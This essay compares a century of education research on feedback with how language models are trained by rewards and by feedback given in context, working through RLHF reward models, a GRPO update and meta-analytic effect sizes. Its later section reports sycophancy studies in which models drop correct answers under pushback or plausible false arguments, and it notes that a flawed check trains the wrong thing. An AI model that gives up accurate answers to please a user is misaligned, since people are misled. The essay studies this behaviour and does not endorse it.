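# What education research on feedback can and cannot tell us about training AI

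## What feedback is in a classroom and in model training

Feedback in education is information that learners get about how well they have done a task, such as a mark on an essay, a corrected sum or a coach's remark about a swimmer's elbow. Educational psychologists have spent about a century measuring when it helps, when it does nothing and when it leaves people worse off. AI developers also train their models with what they call feedback, most of it numerical. A program or a second model scores an output, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Because the two fields share a word, people often apply advice from one to the other, such as praising effort or marking the working as well as the answer. Only some of that advice has a counterpart in the mathematics of training, and identifying it requires a fairly exact understanding of how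 feedback works in both fields.

### The classroom vocabulary

In an influential 1996 review, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi studied feedback interventions, which they defined as information about a learner's performance that an outside agent deliberately provides. The definition intentionally excludes what a darts player learns from seeing the dart miss, because nobody intervened. Hattie and Timperley's 2007 review, *The Power of Feedback*, defines feedback more broadly. The agent can be a teacher, a parent, a book, the learner or experience, so a pupil who looks up the answer to check a response has also received feedback. Figures from the two reviews therefore cover slightly different things.

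Feedback also differs in the information it gives the learner. Suppose a pupil writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. A grade rates the answer on a scale, here with no marks because it is wrong. A correction gives the right answer, 5/4. An explanation identifies the mistake, which was to add the numerators and the denominators separately instead of first converting 1/2 to 2/4. The explanation helps most directly with the next sum, although a patient pupil may work out the mistake from the correction.

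To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. If pupils who got comments average 75 on a test, pupils who got none average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the first group did better than about 69% of the second group. A negative *d* means that the group with feedback did worse. A moderator is a feature of a study, such as the pupils' age or the kind of comment, that is associated with larger or smaller effects.

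### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes the probabilities using billions of numbers called weights, and training a model means changing its weights.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat a language model as a policy. The situation in which it acts is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the model is also a policy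 over whole answers. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 comes up 36% of the time.

Training begins with pretraining, which runs through an enormous body of text and, at each position, raises the probability of the token that came next. Nobody grades the model's predictions. The result is a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question. Asked for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions, because in the training text one quiz question usually follows another (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then moved on to an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model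 with further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

Part of that further training is still imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions paired with good answers and adjust the model to make each token in those answers more probable.

In reward-based training, the model has no text to copy. It writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This resembles the law of effect in psychology, the principle that reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it. The reward is only a number. Verma stresses that a model that tries things may find a method that no demonstration contained, whereas a model that imitates can at best match its demonstrators. But the gain can be modest. In Verma's experiments on fairly small models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the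 first attempt by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do.

### Where the rewards come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward goes back to human judgments, usually at one remove. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on those choices. It is typically a language model refitted to put out one number instead of text, and its scores *r* have to predict the choices by this rule:

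P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A to B, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, and a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning, unlike 3 out of 10 on a school test.

Once the reward model is trained, it scores outputs in place of people during reinforcement learning, so the people whose judgments trained it don't have to see the outputs it rewards. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that ChatGPT was modeled on, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point because, according to Liu and colleagues, a reward model is accurate only on text similar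 to the text it was trained on.

The other main source is the verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. For example, the check may test whether a final number matches the known answer, or whether code passes its unit tests (small programs that run the code and inspect the result). Flattery has no effect on such a check, but the check can still test the wrong thing, and Verma warns that training will then improve the wrong thing.

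Developers combine these methods. The recipe for Tülu 3, which Lambert helped to write, uses about a million examples to imitate, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning (RL) on roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In 2026, several laboratories first train a set of specialist models, each with a good deal of RL, and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3 had nine specialists. AI models therefore learn from rewards in one part of a longer process, and much of the rest is imitation.

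### One update, step by step

DeepSeek's group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to turn rewards into weight changes, particularly for reasoning tasks. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes four attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A program then compares each final number with the correct answer, 408.

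| Attempt | Working | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 418 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 158, total 398 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | "About 400" | 0 | −0.25 |

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the mean reward, which is 0.25 here, so the advantage is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for the first attempt and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each of the others.

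The procedure then goes through the attempts token by token. For each token it works out which change in the weights would make that token more likely at that place, multiplies the change by the attempt's advantage, and adds everything up:

change in weights ∝ Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇ log π(token *t* of attempt *i* | question and earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the token, ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability, and A_i is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The 0.75 multiplies a small step, so it does not mean that any probability rises by 0.75. Standard GRPO also stops using a token in the update once its probability has moved past a set ratio.

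Every token in an attempt gets the same push. Attempt 2 went wrong only in the last addition, but each token in its correct opening gets −0.25, the same as the error. The method can still separate the correct opening from the error because it combines pushes across attempts. Attempts 1 and 2 open with identical tokens, and the pushes on those tokens add up to +0.5, while the wrong total gets −0.25 with nothing to offset it.

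Someone used to school marks may also find it odd that the update makes the failed attempts less likely even though none of them got a negative mark. This happens because each reward is compared with the average for the model's own attempts. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been 0 and the rewards would have changed nothing. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as stalling in such cases. Verma's first run stayed at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet produce an attempt that passed.

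The example uses the version of GRPO without normalization. The original formula, repeated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.43, so the advantages would become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With one success in sixteen attempts, it magnifies the advantages about fourfold, compared with twofold for an even split. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that dividing by a very small number can make training unstable. Liu and colleagues also criticise a second division, by the length of the attempt, because it reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Their variant drops both divisions. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping the first, because a question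 that only one attempt solves may be the one most worth learning from, and without the division it counts for less.

### Feedback that changes weights and feedback that the model reads

In this update, the training procedure uses the mark of +0.75 as a multiplier when it changes the weights, but the mark never appears in the model's input text. When the model is next given 17 × 24, it has slightly different probabilities and no record of the mark.

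Models also get feedback that a teacher would recognise. Hübotter and colleagues show a message from a programming exercise that reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. Adding that message to the model's text will probably change its next attempt, because the model's output probabilities depend on all the text so far. This is in-context feedback, which the model can use at once without any change to its weights.

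*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback given in words, sorts the field largely by how long the effect of the feedback lasts. A remark such as "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4" redirects one piece of work and leaves the model unchanged for the next. Some systems extend the effect by saving such remarks and loading them again later, but the model still has to read them each time.

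The same feedback can help a model revise its current work and later be used to train it. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs by itself) drafts a repair, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, developers collect its successful and failed runs and train the model on them, which affects everything it does from then on. Training can leave out much of the information in the original feedback. If a reviewer writes that answer A beats answer B because A covers an unusual case, the usual training record is a preference pair, which shows that A was preferred but omits the reason. Self-distillation is meant to preserve more of this information by training a model to match the predictions it makes when shown something extra, such as an error message.

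A single comment can affect a pupil in several ways. A child who reads "remember the common denominator" can use the remark now, may still know it on Friday, and may feel encouraged or annoyed by it. For a model, comments in the context and rewards in training have separate effects, so a classroom finding can hold for one kind of feedback and fail for the other. A harsh comment in the context is text that can change what the model writes next, but a reward of 0 has no tone. The reward also fits Kluger and DeNisi's definition of feedback badly, because an outside agent provides it deliberately but the information goes to the training procedure and never to the learner.

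To judge whether a finding about pupils applies to model training, we need to know its cause and check whether that cause exists in the training process. Suppose late comments help pupils less because they have forgotten what they were thinking. The training procedure works from a complete record of the attempt, so nothing is forgotten and the finding gives no reason to give rewards sooner. Or suppose a pupil who fails every exercise learns little because nothing separates the better tries from the worse. GRPO has the same problem when all four attempts in a group score zero.

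## How often feedback helps learners and why it sometimes harms them

Feedback improves people's performance on average, but surprisingly often it makes it worse. The main evidence is a meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), which pooled the results of 131 papers, with 607 effect sizes and over 12,000 participants. It included only studies that compared people who got feedback, and no other new treatment, with a control group who got none. The papers covered laboratories and workplaces as well as classrooms. The mean effect was *d* = 0.41, which puts the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of the people without it. But in over 38% of the comparisons, the group with feedback did worse.

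Some of these negative results came from one researcher's experiments on learned helplessness, in which experimenters repeatedly tell people they have failed and many then stop trying. Without those experiments, the share of negative results is 33%.

Chance explains little of this. Small studies give varying results even if a treatment always has the same effect, but Kluger and DeNisi calculated that such sampling error would produce a variance of only 0.09, and they found a variance of 0.97. A variance of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. If every treatment had a true effect of 0.41, a result would be negative only if it fell more than 0.41/0.3 = 1.37 standard deviations below that effect, which happens about 9% of the time.

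A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how many treatments really did harm. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88, a standard deviation of about 0.94. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.41, zero lies 0.41/0.94 = 0.44 standard deviations below the mean, so about 33% of treatments had a negative true effect. Because *d* compares group averages, a treatment with a slightly negative effect may still have helped many of the people who got it.

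### Later estimates and what lowered them

Hattie and Timperley's 2007 review put the average effect of feedback on school achievement at 0.79. They averaged the results of earlier meta-analyses, giving each the same weight regardless of how many studies it contained. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the individual studies. They collected 994 effects from 435 studies and found a mean of 0.55, which fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme values. About 17% of the effects were negative.

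The drop from 0.79 probably has several causes. Wisniewski and colleagues counted each study once, whereas the earlier method counted a study again each time it appeared in another of the old meta-analyses. They also gave precise results more weight and left out studies that were unrelated to education, did not measure learning or lacked the necessary data. They think these exclusions mattered most. Their random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, does not explain the drop, because the older fixed-effect model would have given an even lower mean of 0.41.

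The most extreme values came from Standley's meta-analysis of music as a reward, which listed effects of 1.74, 3.88, 5.60 and 11.98 for one study with a maths test. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 11.98 would be a gain of about 120 points. The original study gave no standard deviations, so Wisniewski and colleagues could not recalculate the figures. They also could not see how two experimental and two control groups had produced four effects.

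Weaker research designs gave larger effects. Studies with a control group found an average effect of 0.42, while studies that only tested the same pupils before and after averaged 0.63, presumably because pupils also improve through ordinary teaching and practice. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36. A study in which feedback did nothing may never reach a journal, but a doctoral student usually has to submit the dissertation whatever the result. The scatter of results fits this explanation, since it was lopsided among journal articles and roughly symmetrical among dissertations.

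These biases probably also hide some harm. In a before-and-after study, feedback looks harmful only if it more than cancels the pupils' ordinary progress, so the true share of harmful treatments is probably above 17%. The higher share in the 1996 review may not hold for schools either, because so much of the research it covers was done outside them.

The lowest recent estimate comes from a review by the EPPI-Centre for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity. *The impact of feedback on student attainment* (Newman, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) included only school studies published since 2000 in which feedback was the whole treatment. Of its 51 studies, which involved about 14,400 pupils, 40 were randomised experiments. The studies with a low or moderate risk of bias gave a pooled effect of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.25), measured as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected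 for small samples. An effect of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The figure may be low partly because some control pupils were getting their school's usual feedback, so the studies partly measured what the new feedback added to it.

Other reviews have found effects closer to the 1996 mean. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an effect of 0.41 for 116 treatments that delivered feedback digitally. *Feedback for Promoting Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* found an effect of 0.47 over 15 studies, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.93. Its estimate for spoken feedback alone is −0.09, with an interval from −1.01 to 0.83, which is compatible with large harm or large benefit. Kluger and DeNisi had found weaker effects on physical tasks than on others, but these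 15 studies are too few to confirm or refute that.

Critics doubt that such averages mean much. One, writing in Education Week (2018), reviewed the studies behind Hattie's figure and found many tiny, brief laboratory experiments, studies without control groups, and tests designed by the researchers themselves. Such tests may match the treatment so closely that they exaggerate what pupils learned.

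The education researcher Adrian Simpson has a more basic objection, that studies with different control groups measure different things. Suppose pupils who get comments average 75 on a test, pupils who get only marks average 73 and pupils who get nothing average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. The same comments then have an effect of 0.2 in a study that compares them with marks and 0.5 in a study that compares them with nothing. The mean of 0.35 describes neither comparison. When Ollie Lovell raised this objection in a podcast interview, Hattie called it reasonable but replied that most studies compare a treatment with no treatment. That defence is weaker for recent school trials, which often compare a treatment with normal teaching.

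In 2025, 50 feedback researchers met to discuss the state of the field. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Feedback* that there is no clear consensus on what makes feedback effective. Some participants warned against treating the meta-analyses as conclusive, because many of the underlying studies may be too small, and there were calls for a large international randomised trial. For a school considering adding feedback to its normal lessons, 0.17 is probably a better guide than 0.79. But the school can't predict from an average whether its own version will be harmful. For that, it needs some idea of how feedback causes harm.

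### Why the law of effect was not enough

In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi trace the belief that feedback almost always works to two psychologists, Edward Thorndike and R. B. Ammons. Thorndike's law of effect treats positive feedback as a reward that strengthens correct behaviour and negative feedback as a punishment that weakens incorrect behaviour. Both should therefore help, and the law gives no reason to expect accurate feedback to make anyone perform worse.

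In 1913 Thorndike noted a counterexample, that school grades can impede learning. He suggested that this happens because grades are too unspecific and compare pupils with one another. Kluger and DeNisi reply that the law of effect cannot explain why comparison would matter. They think a better explanation is that comparison makes pupils ask how well they are doing relative to others instead of how to improve. The data also don't consistently support the idea that more specific feedback works better. Some researchers suggested that a moderate amount of detail might be best, but the evidence for that was inconsistent too.

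Ammons's influential 1956 review concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation, but it left out results that didn't fit. For example, the psychologist Sidney Pressey had built a mechanical device that showed students immediately whether their multiple-choice answers were right. He reported that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including the learning of Russian vocabulary. Ammons mentioned only the improvement. The review also offered little evidence that feedback increases motivation. Part of that evidence was that people like to receive feedback, which, as Kluger and DeNisi point out, is different from wanting to do better.

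### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain how the same kind of feedback can help some people and harm others. In this theory, people respond to feedback by comparing their performance with a standard. Suppose a pupil hopes for 80 on a maths test and gets 62. The pupil wants to eliminate the 18-point gap and can respond in four ways. They can study harder or differently, lower the standard and decide that 60 is good enough, abandon the standard and stop caring about maths, or reject the feedback, perhaps by deciding that the test was unfair. Only the first response is likely to raise the next mark.

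People can act only on the gaps they attend to, and their attention is limited. Kluger and DeNisi distinguish three levels at which it can rest:

- **Task learning:** the details of how to do the task, such as how to find a common denominator.
- **Task motivation:** the task as a whole, including how far the pupil still is from finishing it well.
- **Meta-task processes:** wider goals and the self, as when the pupil wonders "Am I just bad at maths?"

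Feedback can move attention from one level to another. When it moves attention to the self, it uses up mental capacity that the task needs, and it can stir up feelings that get in the way. Kluger and DeNisi therefore predicted that feedback would help less as it drew attention away from the task and towards the self. They tested this by comparing the studies in their 1996 review:

| Feature of the study | Mean *d* where high or present | Mean *d* where low or absent |
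|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task complexity | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Goal setting | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Feedback on change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Feedback helped little when it threatened self-esteem, and both praise and discouraging comments were associated with weak or negative effects. The average benefit almost disappeared on complex tasks, which leave less mental capacity to spare. Kluger and DeNisi note that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from it. They advise combining feedback with clear goals, because comments about an agreed goal are more likely to keep attention on the task.

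The table gives the theory moderate support. It compares studies that differ in many ways, so the complex tasks may also have been longer or less familiar. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary and admitted that they could not explain why feedback should work differently for playing tennis and for managing employees. The theory also deals mainly with motivation and explains less about how people learn from the content of feedback.

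A single performance score may also hide opposite effects on different parts of a task. Kluger and DeNisi cite an experiment by Kairi in which people spotted the odd one out among three lights and hit it. Some worked alone and others with an experimenter sitting beside them. The observed group moved their hands faster but took slightly longer to react, though the slower reaction could have been due to chance. If feedback affects attention the way being observed does, it might speed up the easy part of a task and disrupt the part that needs thought.

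More recent work supports the idea that people often fail to use feedback. Meyer and colleagues report that many students do not engage with their feedback at all. In one study presented in 2025, negative feedback made students feel more threatened and less capable, and they did not use it.

### Causes of harm that weight updates lack

We can check these causes against the GRPO update for 17 × 24. The model cannot reject the mark, because the update formula has no term for whether the model agrees. It cannot abandon the task either, because the developers decide how many attempts it makes and when training stops. The update itself computes the change in behaviour that a teacher can only hope for.

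Lowering the standard has a rough counterpart in the baseline, which is the average reward of the model's attempts and so falls when the model does badly. But a lower baseline does not lower the goal of training. A right answer has an advantage of +0.75 if a quarter of the attempts succeed, and +0.1 if nine in ten do. In both cases the update favours right answers over wrong ones, and the highest available reward stays at 1.

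A model in training can nevertheless seem to resist feedback, for two reasons. First, if it answers a question correctly only 1% of the time, a group of four attempts has a 0.99⁴, or 96%, chance of containing no correct answer, and when all four fail, the update changes nothing. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 53%. Second, a model computes each token's probability from a raw score, and the push on that score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. With the same advantage, a token at 99% therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that a token at 50% gets. More attempts or easier questions will help such a model, but reassurance, which might help a discouraged pupil, is not part of the update calculation.

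A reward also has no tone, so the update involves no threat to a sense of self. The model does not have to divide limited attention between the sum and its reputation while the procedure adjusts its weights. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have a component called attention, but it determines which earlier tokens influence the next one and is unrelated to self-consciousness.

Kluger and DeNisi found the law of effect too simple for people, but it describes this update fairly well. The model influences the process mainly by writing the attempts, and an answer it never produces cannot receive a reward.

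The finding that about a third of feedback treatments do harm does not carry over to weight updates, because it comes from studies of people, who have goals, limited attention and self-esteem. Reward training can also damage a model. In Verma's experiments, it reduced the number of problems the models solved when given 64 attempts at each. But we cannot estimate how often this happens from studies of pupils, because it depends on the rewards and the training runs.

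### When the model reads the feedback

A model can reject feedback more easily when the feedback is given in context. The model's response also depends on the other text in the context, including its own earlier answer, and the correction may not outweigh that text.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use feedback under nearly ideal conditions. Five strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on nine sets of problems that ranged from trivia to competition mathematics. After each wrong answer, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. It had the right answer and, for some sets, the full solution, but a filter stopped it from giving the final answer away. The model being tested could try each problem up to ten times and could see its earlier answers and all the feedback.

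Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, even the best models ended 15–25% below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options after being told they were wrong, even though with four options, crossing out each failed choice would reach the right one by the fourth try.

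Jiang and colleagues sorted the strongest model's remaining errors by cause. In most of them, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model had failed to use it. None of the explanations they tested for this failure, including overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter, accounted for it. Making the models' choices more random and ruling out earlier wrong answers helped but did not solve the problem. Models, like pupils, sometimes fail to act on good feedback. The similarity is only in the outcome, since pupils may be protecting their self-esteem and nobody has yet found the cause in models.

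This experiment could not have shown feedback doing harm, because the models got feedback only on wrong answers and kept every right one. In ordinary use, someone who questions a model's answer often does not know whether it is right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tests pushback on both right and wrong answers in two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. When the first answer was right, pushback led the Qwen model to switch to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and the Llama model 43.1% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, pushback led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Switching to the right answer is harder, because a question usually has just one right answer and many wrong ones.

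Even so, challenging every answer can lower a model's score considerably. Suppose the Qwen model gets 70 out of 100 answers right. At these rates, it would abandon about 29 of those right answers and correct about 4 wrong ones, leaving 45 right. The challenge would raise its score only if it had started with fewer than about 23 right answers. One cause of such behaviour is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which it can learn from people's ratings of its answers.

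Larger models can also give up right answers, including when a challenger offers an argument instead of just disagreeing. In *Who Flips?* (2026), after a model answers correctly, another model gives it a coherent argument for a wrong option. Tests of seven frontier models showed that some answers an ordinary benchmark would mark as correct were unstable under this challenge. Changing an answer because of a plausible argument is more reasonable than changing it because someone sounds annoyed, but in this test the new answer is still wrong.

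A raw count of changed answers can overstate the effect of pushback, because a model may also change its answer when someone merely repeats the question. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) therefore ran every conversation twice, once with a line of pushback and once with that line deleted. They measured the effect of the pushback as the difference in the rate of changed answers between the two versions. They collected about 760,000 replays from eleven frontier models. Without any pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of changed answers reached 26% in one condition. Anyone relying on a raw count would have wrongly attributed all of those changes to pushback.

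Most of their questions were moral judgments about short stories, for which they assumed no correct answer. The models' reactions depended heavily on what the user wrote. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was smaller for the stated opinion (13.1 points) than for the mild dispute (21.7 points). Across the models, the ranking under one kind of pushback had almost no relation to the ranking under the other. A test with only one kind of challenge can therefore make a model look firm or weak just because of which challenge it uses.

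The effect of an opinion also depended on the model's uncertainty, which Huang and Zhang measured by asking the same question many times and seeing how evenly the answers split. In pooled results from ten of the models, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model was divided than on questions where it always gave the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions and by 25.5 points overall. Claude Opus 5 did not move at any level of uncertainty. It is often sensible to give other people's opinions more weight when unsure, so changing an answer to a divided moral question is weaker evidence of a fault than abandoning a correct answer.

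Two insulting lines of pushback had less effect on the models than civil disputes did, contrary to what a theory of threatened self-esteem might suggest. The harm also arises differently in models. Kluger and DeNisi were trying to explain why people may do worse even after accurate feedback, whereas a model that gives up a right answer usually does so after a challenge that was false or had no content.

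Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which let them distinguish a model correcting an error from one just giving in. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work. Adding a written derivation to the model's earlier turn could make it keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" contains no information about the arithmetic, so any improvement has to come from the model's own recalculation.

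## How much information the feedback carries

A tick or a cross, a corrected answer and an explanation of the mistake contain increasing amounts of information, and in school studies the benefit increases with them. Wisniewski and colleagues classified 319 of their effects by type of feedback:

| Type of feedback | What the learner gets | Effects | Mean *d* | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
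| Reward or punishment | Something pleasant or unpleasant after a response | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer is right, and the right answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | The same, plus help with how to work | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

An effect of 0.99 would put the average pupil with high-information feedback ahead of about 84% of the pupils without it, compared with 68% for corrective feedback. The ranking is plausible, but the figure of 0.99 is shaky. At the whole collection's average of about 2.3 effects per study, the 42 effects would come from only about 18 studies. The coders worked from the articles' abstracts, and the definition of high-information feedback is inconsistent about whether it must include help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation. The research is also old, with a median publication year of 1985.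 The averages for each type of feedback combine controlled studies with before-and-after studies, which tend to give larger effects.

The studies also differ in more than the feedback, as Kluger and DeNisi's comparisons did. A teacher who explains a mistake usually spends longer with the pupil than one who only marks it wrong, so part of the 0.99 may come from extra teaching.

The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the mean effects, and the effects of individual treatments vary much more. We can estimate from the width of the interval and the disagreement between studies that the true effects of high-information treatments have a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a bell curve, 95% lie between about 0.1 and 1.9. The same calculation for corrective feedback gives a range from about −0.7 to 1.6, so many corrective treatments work better than many high-information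 ones.

### Comments, grades and both together

In *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler and Nisan (1986) made a fairer comparison by giving different feedback to similar pupils, 261 sixth-graders in nine classes. In each of three sessions, the pupils made words from the letters of a longer word and thought of uses for an object. After each of the first two sessions, three classes got comments, three got grades and three got no feedback. Each comment named one thing the pupil had done well and one they had done less well, such as "You wrote many short words, but not many long ones." The grades ran from 30 to 100 on a curve within each class. Before the third session, the experimenters told the pupils that they would not evaluate it.

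Grades worked about as well as comments on the word puzzle. Scores rose from 38.7 to 55.5 with comments and from 39.8 to 52.6 with grades, and fell from 40.0 to 29.5 without feedback. On the uses puzzle, which rewarded varied and original ideas, scores rose only with comments, from 24.9 to 32.6. They fell from 25.0 to 17.1 with grades and from 24.2 to 15.1 without feedback.

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, repeated the experiment with a group that got both a comment and a grade. Twelve classes took part, four for each kind of feedback. Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils, half of them from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. Averaging the two halves gives these scores for the first session, before any feedback, and for the last:

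| Feedback | Word puzzle, first | Word puzzle, last | Uses puzzle, first | Uses puzzle, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 14.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Grade | 14.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Both | 14.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 12.1 |

Pupils who got both a grade and comments had all the information the comments group had but did far worse. On the word puzzle they did worse even than pupils who got only a grade. Butler's explanation is that a grade draws pupils' attention to how they rank, and that adding a comment does not draw it back to the task. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory. High achievers' scores also suggest that grades affected effort as well as skill. High achievers in the grades group averaged 25.0 on the word puzzle while they still expected another grade, about the same as the 25.4 in the comments group, but only 16.5 when no further grade was coming.

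*Grades Versus Comments* (Guskey, 2019) reports that people who advise teachers to give comments without grades typically cite this 1988 experiment. The experiment is a narrow basis for that advice. Each condition had only four classes, so one unusual class could shift a result, and the analysis did not account for pupils sharing a class. The experiment also lasted a few days and used puzzles rather than schoolwork.

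Other evidence conflicts with the idea that a grade cancels the benefit of a comment. In a 1958 study by Page, described in the education magazine Kappan, pupils who got a standard comment with their grade later scored higher than pupils who got only a score and a grade, and pupils who got an individual comment did better still. A standard comment contains little information about a particular pupil's work, so some of its benefit may have come from encouragement. In a more recent study of a high-stakes test, described by Ohio State University, grades combined with written comments motivated students more than no feedback did.

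The evidence for comments over grades is broader. In *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation*, Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues (2021) found that pupils who got grades achieved more but were less motivated than pupils who got no feedback. Pupils who got grades also achieved less and were less motivated than those who got comments.

### Counting the bits in a reward

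Information theory measures the information in a message in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the result of one attempt contains on average this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries the most information, one bit per attempt, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 5%, the average is only 0.29 bits, because a pass carries 4.3 bits but is rare, and a failure is so likely that it carries only 0.07. In GRPO, the grader contributes only this fraction of a bit, on average, to the update for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

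An error message can contain much more information than a pass/fail result. Suppose a program has 100 lines and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them. A message that identifies the faulty line contains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, as much as about 23 pass/fail results at a 5% pass rate.

But the number of bits does not measure how useful a message is. Each comment in Butler's 1988 experiment ended with one of three standard suggestions, such as trying for more long words, so the choice of suggestion contained at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A whole-number grade from 40 to 99 can contain more, up to log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, but a pupil cannot tell from a grade of 62 whether to look for longer words or more words.

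### Training on comments instead of scores

Numerical rewards can discard the part of a comment that a learner could act on. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, compare an answer that is correct but redundant with one that is compact but full of typos. A grader might give both 0.8, although the answers need different changes.

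Their alternative trains the model on the comments themselves. The model answers questions, a second model comments on the answers, and training then teaches the first model to produce each answer from the question and the comment together. In effect, it learns which answers attract which comments. When someone later wants a good answer, they put a favourable comment before the question. In the ideal case the probabilities become

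P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reviewer writes "correct and clear" on 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of all answers, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% are right and get that comment, and 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% are wrong and get it. If the model is given "correct and clear" before it answers, it should be correct 0.18/0.22 = 82% of the time.

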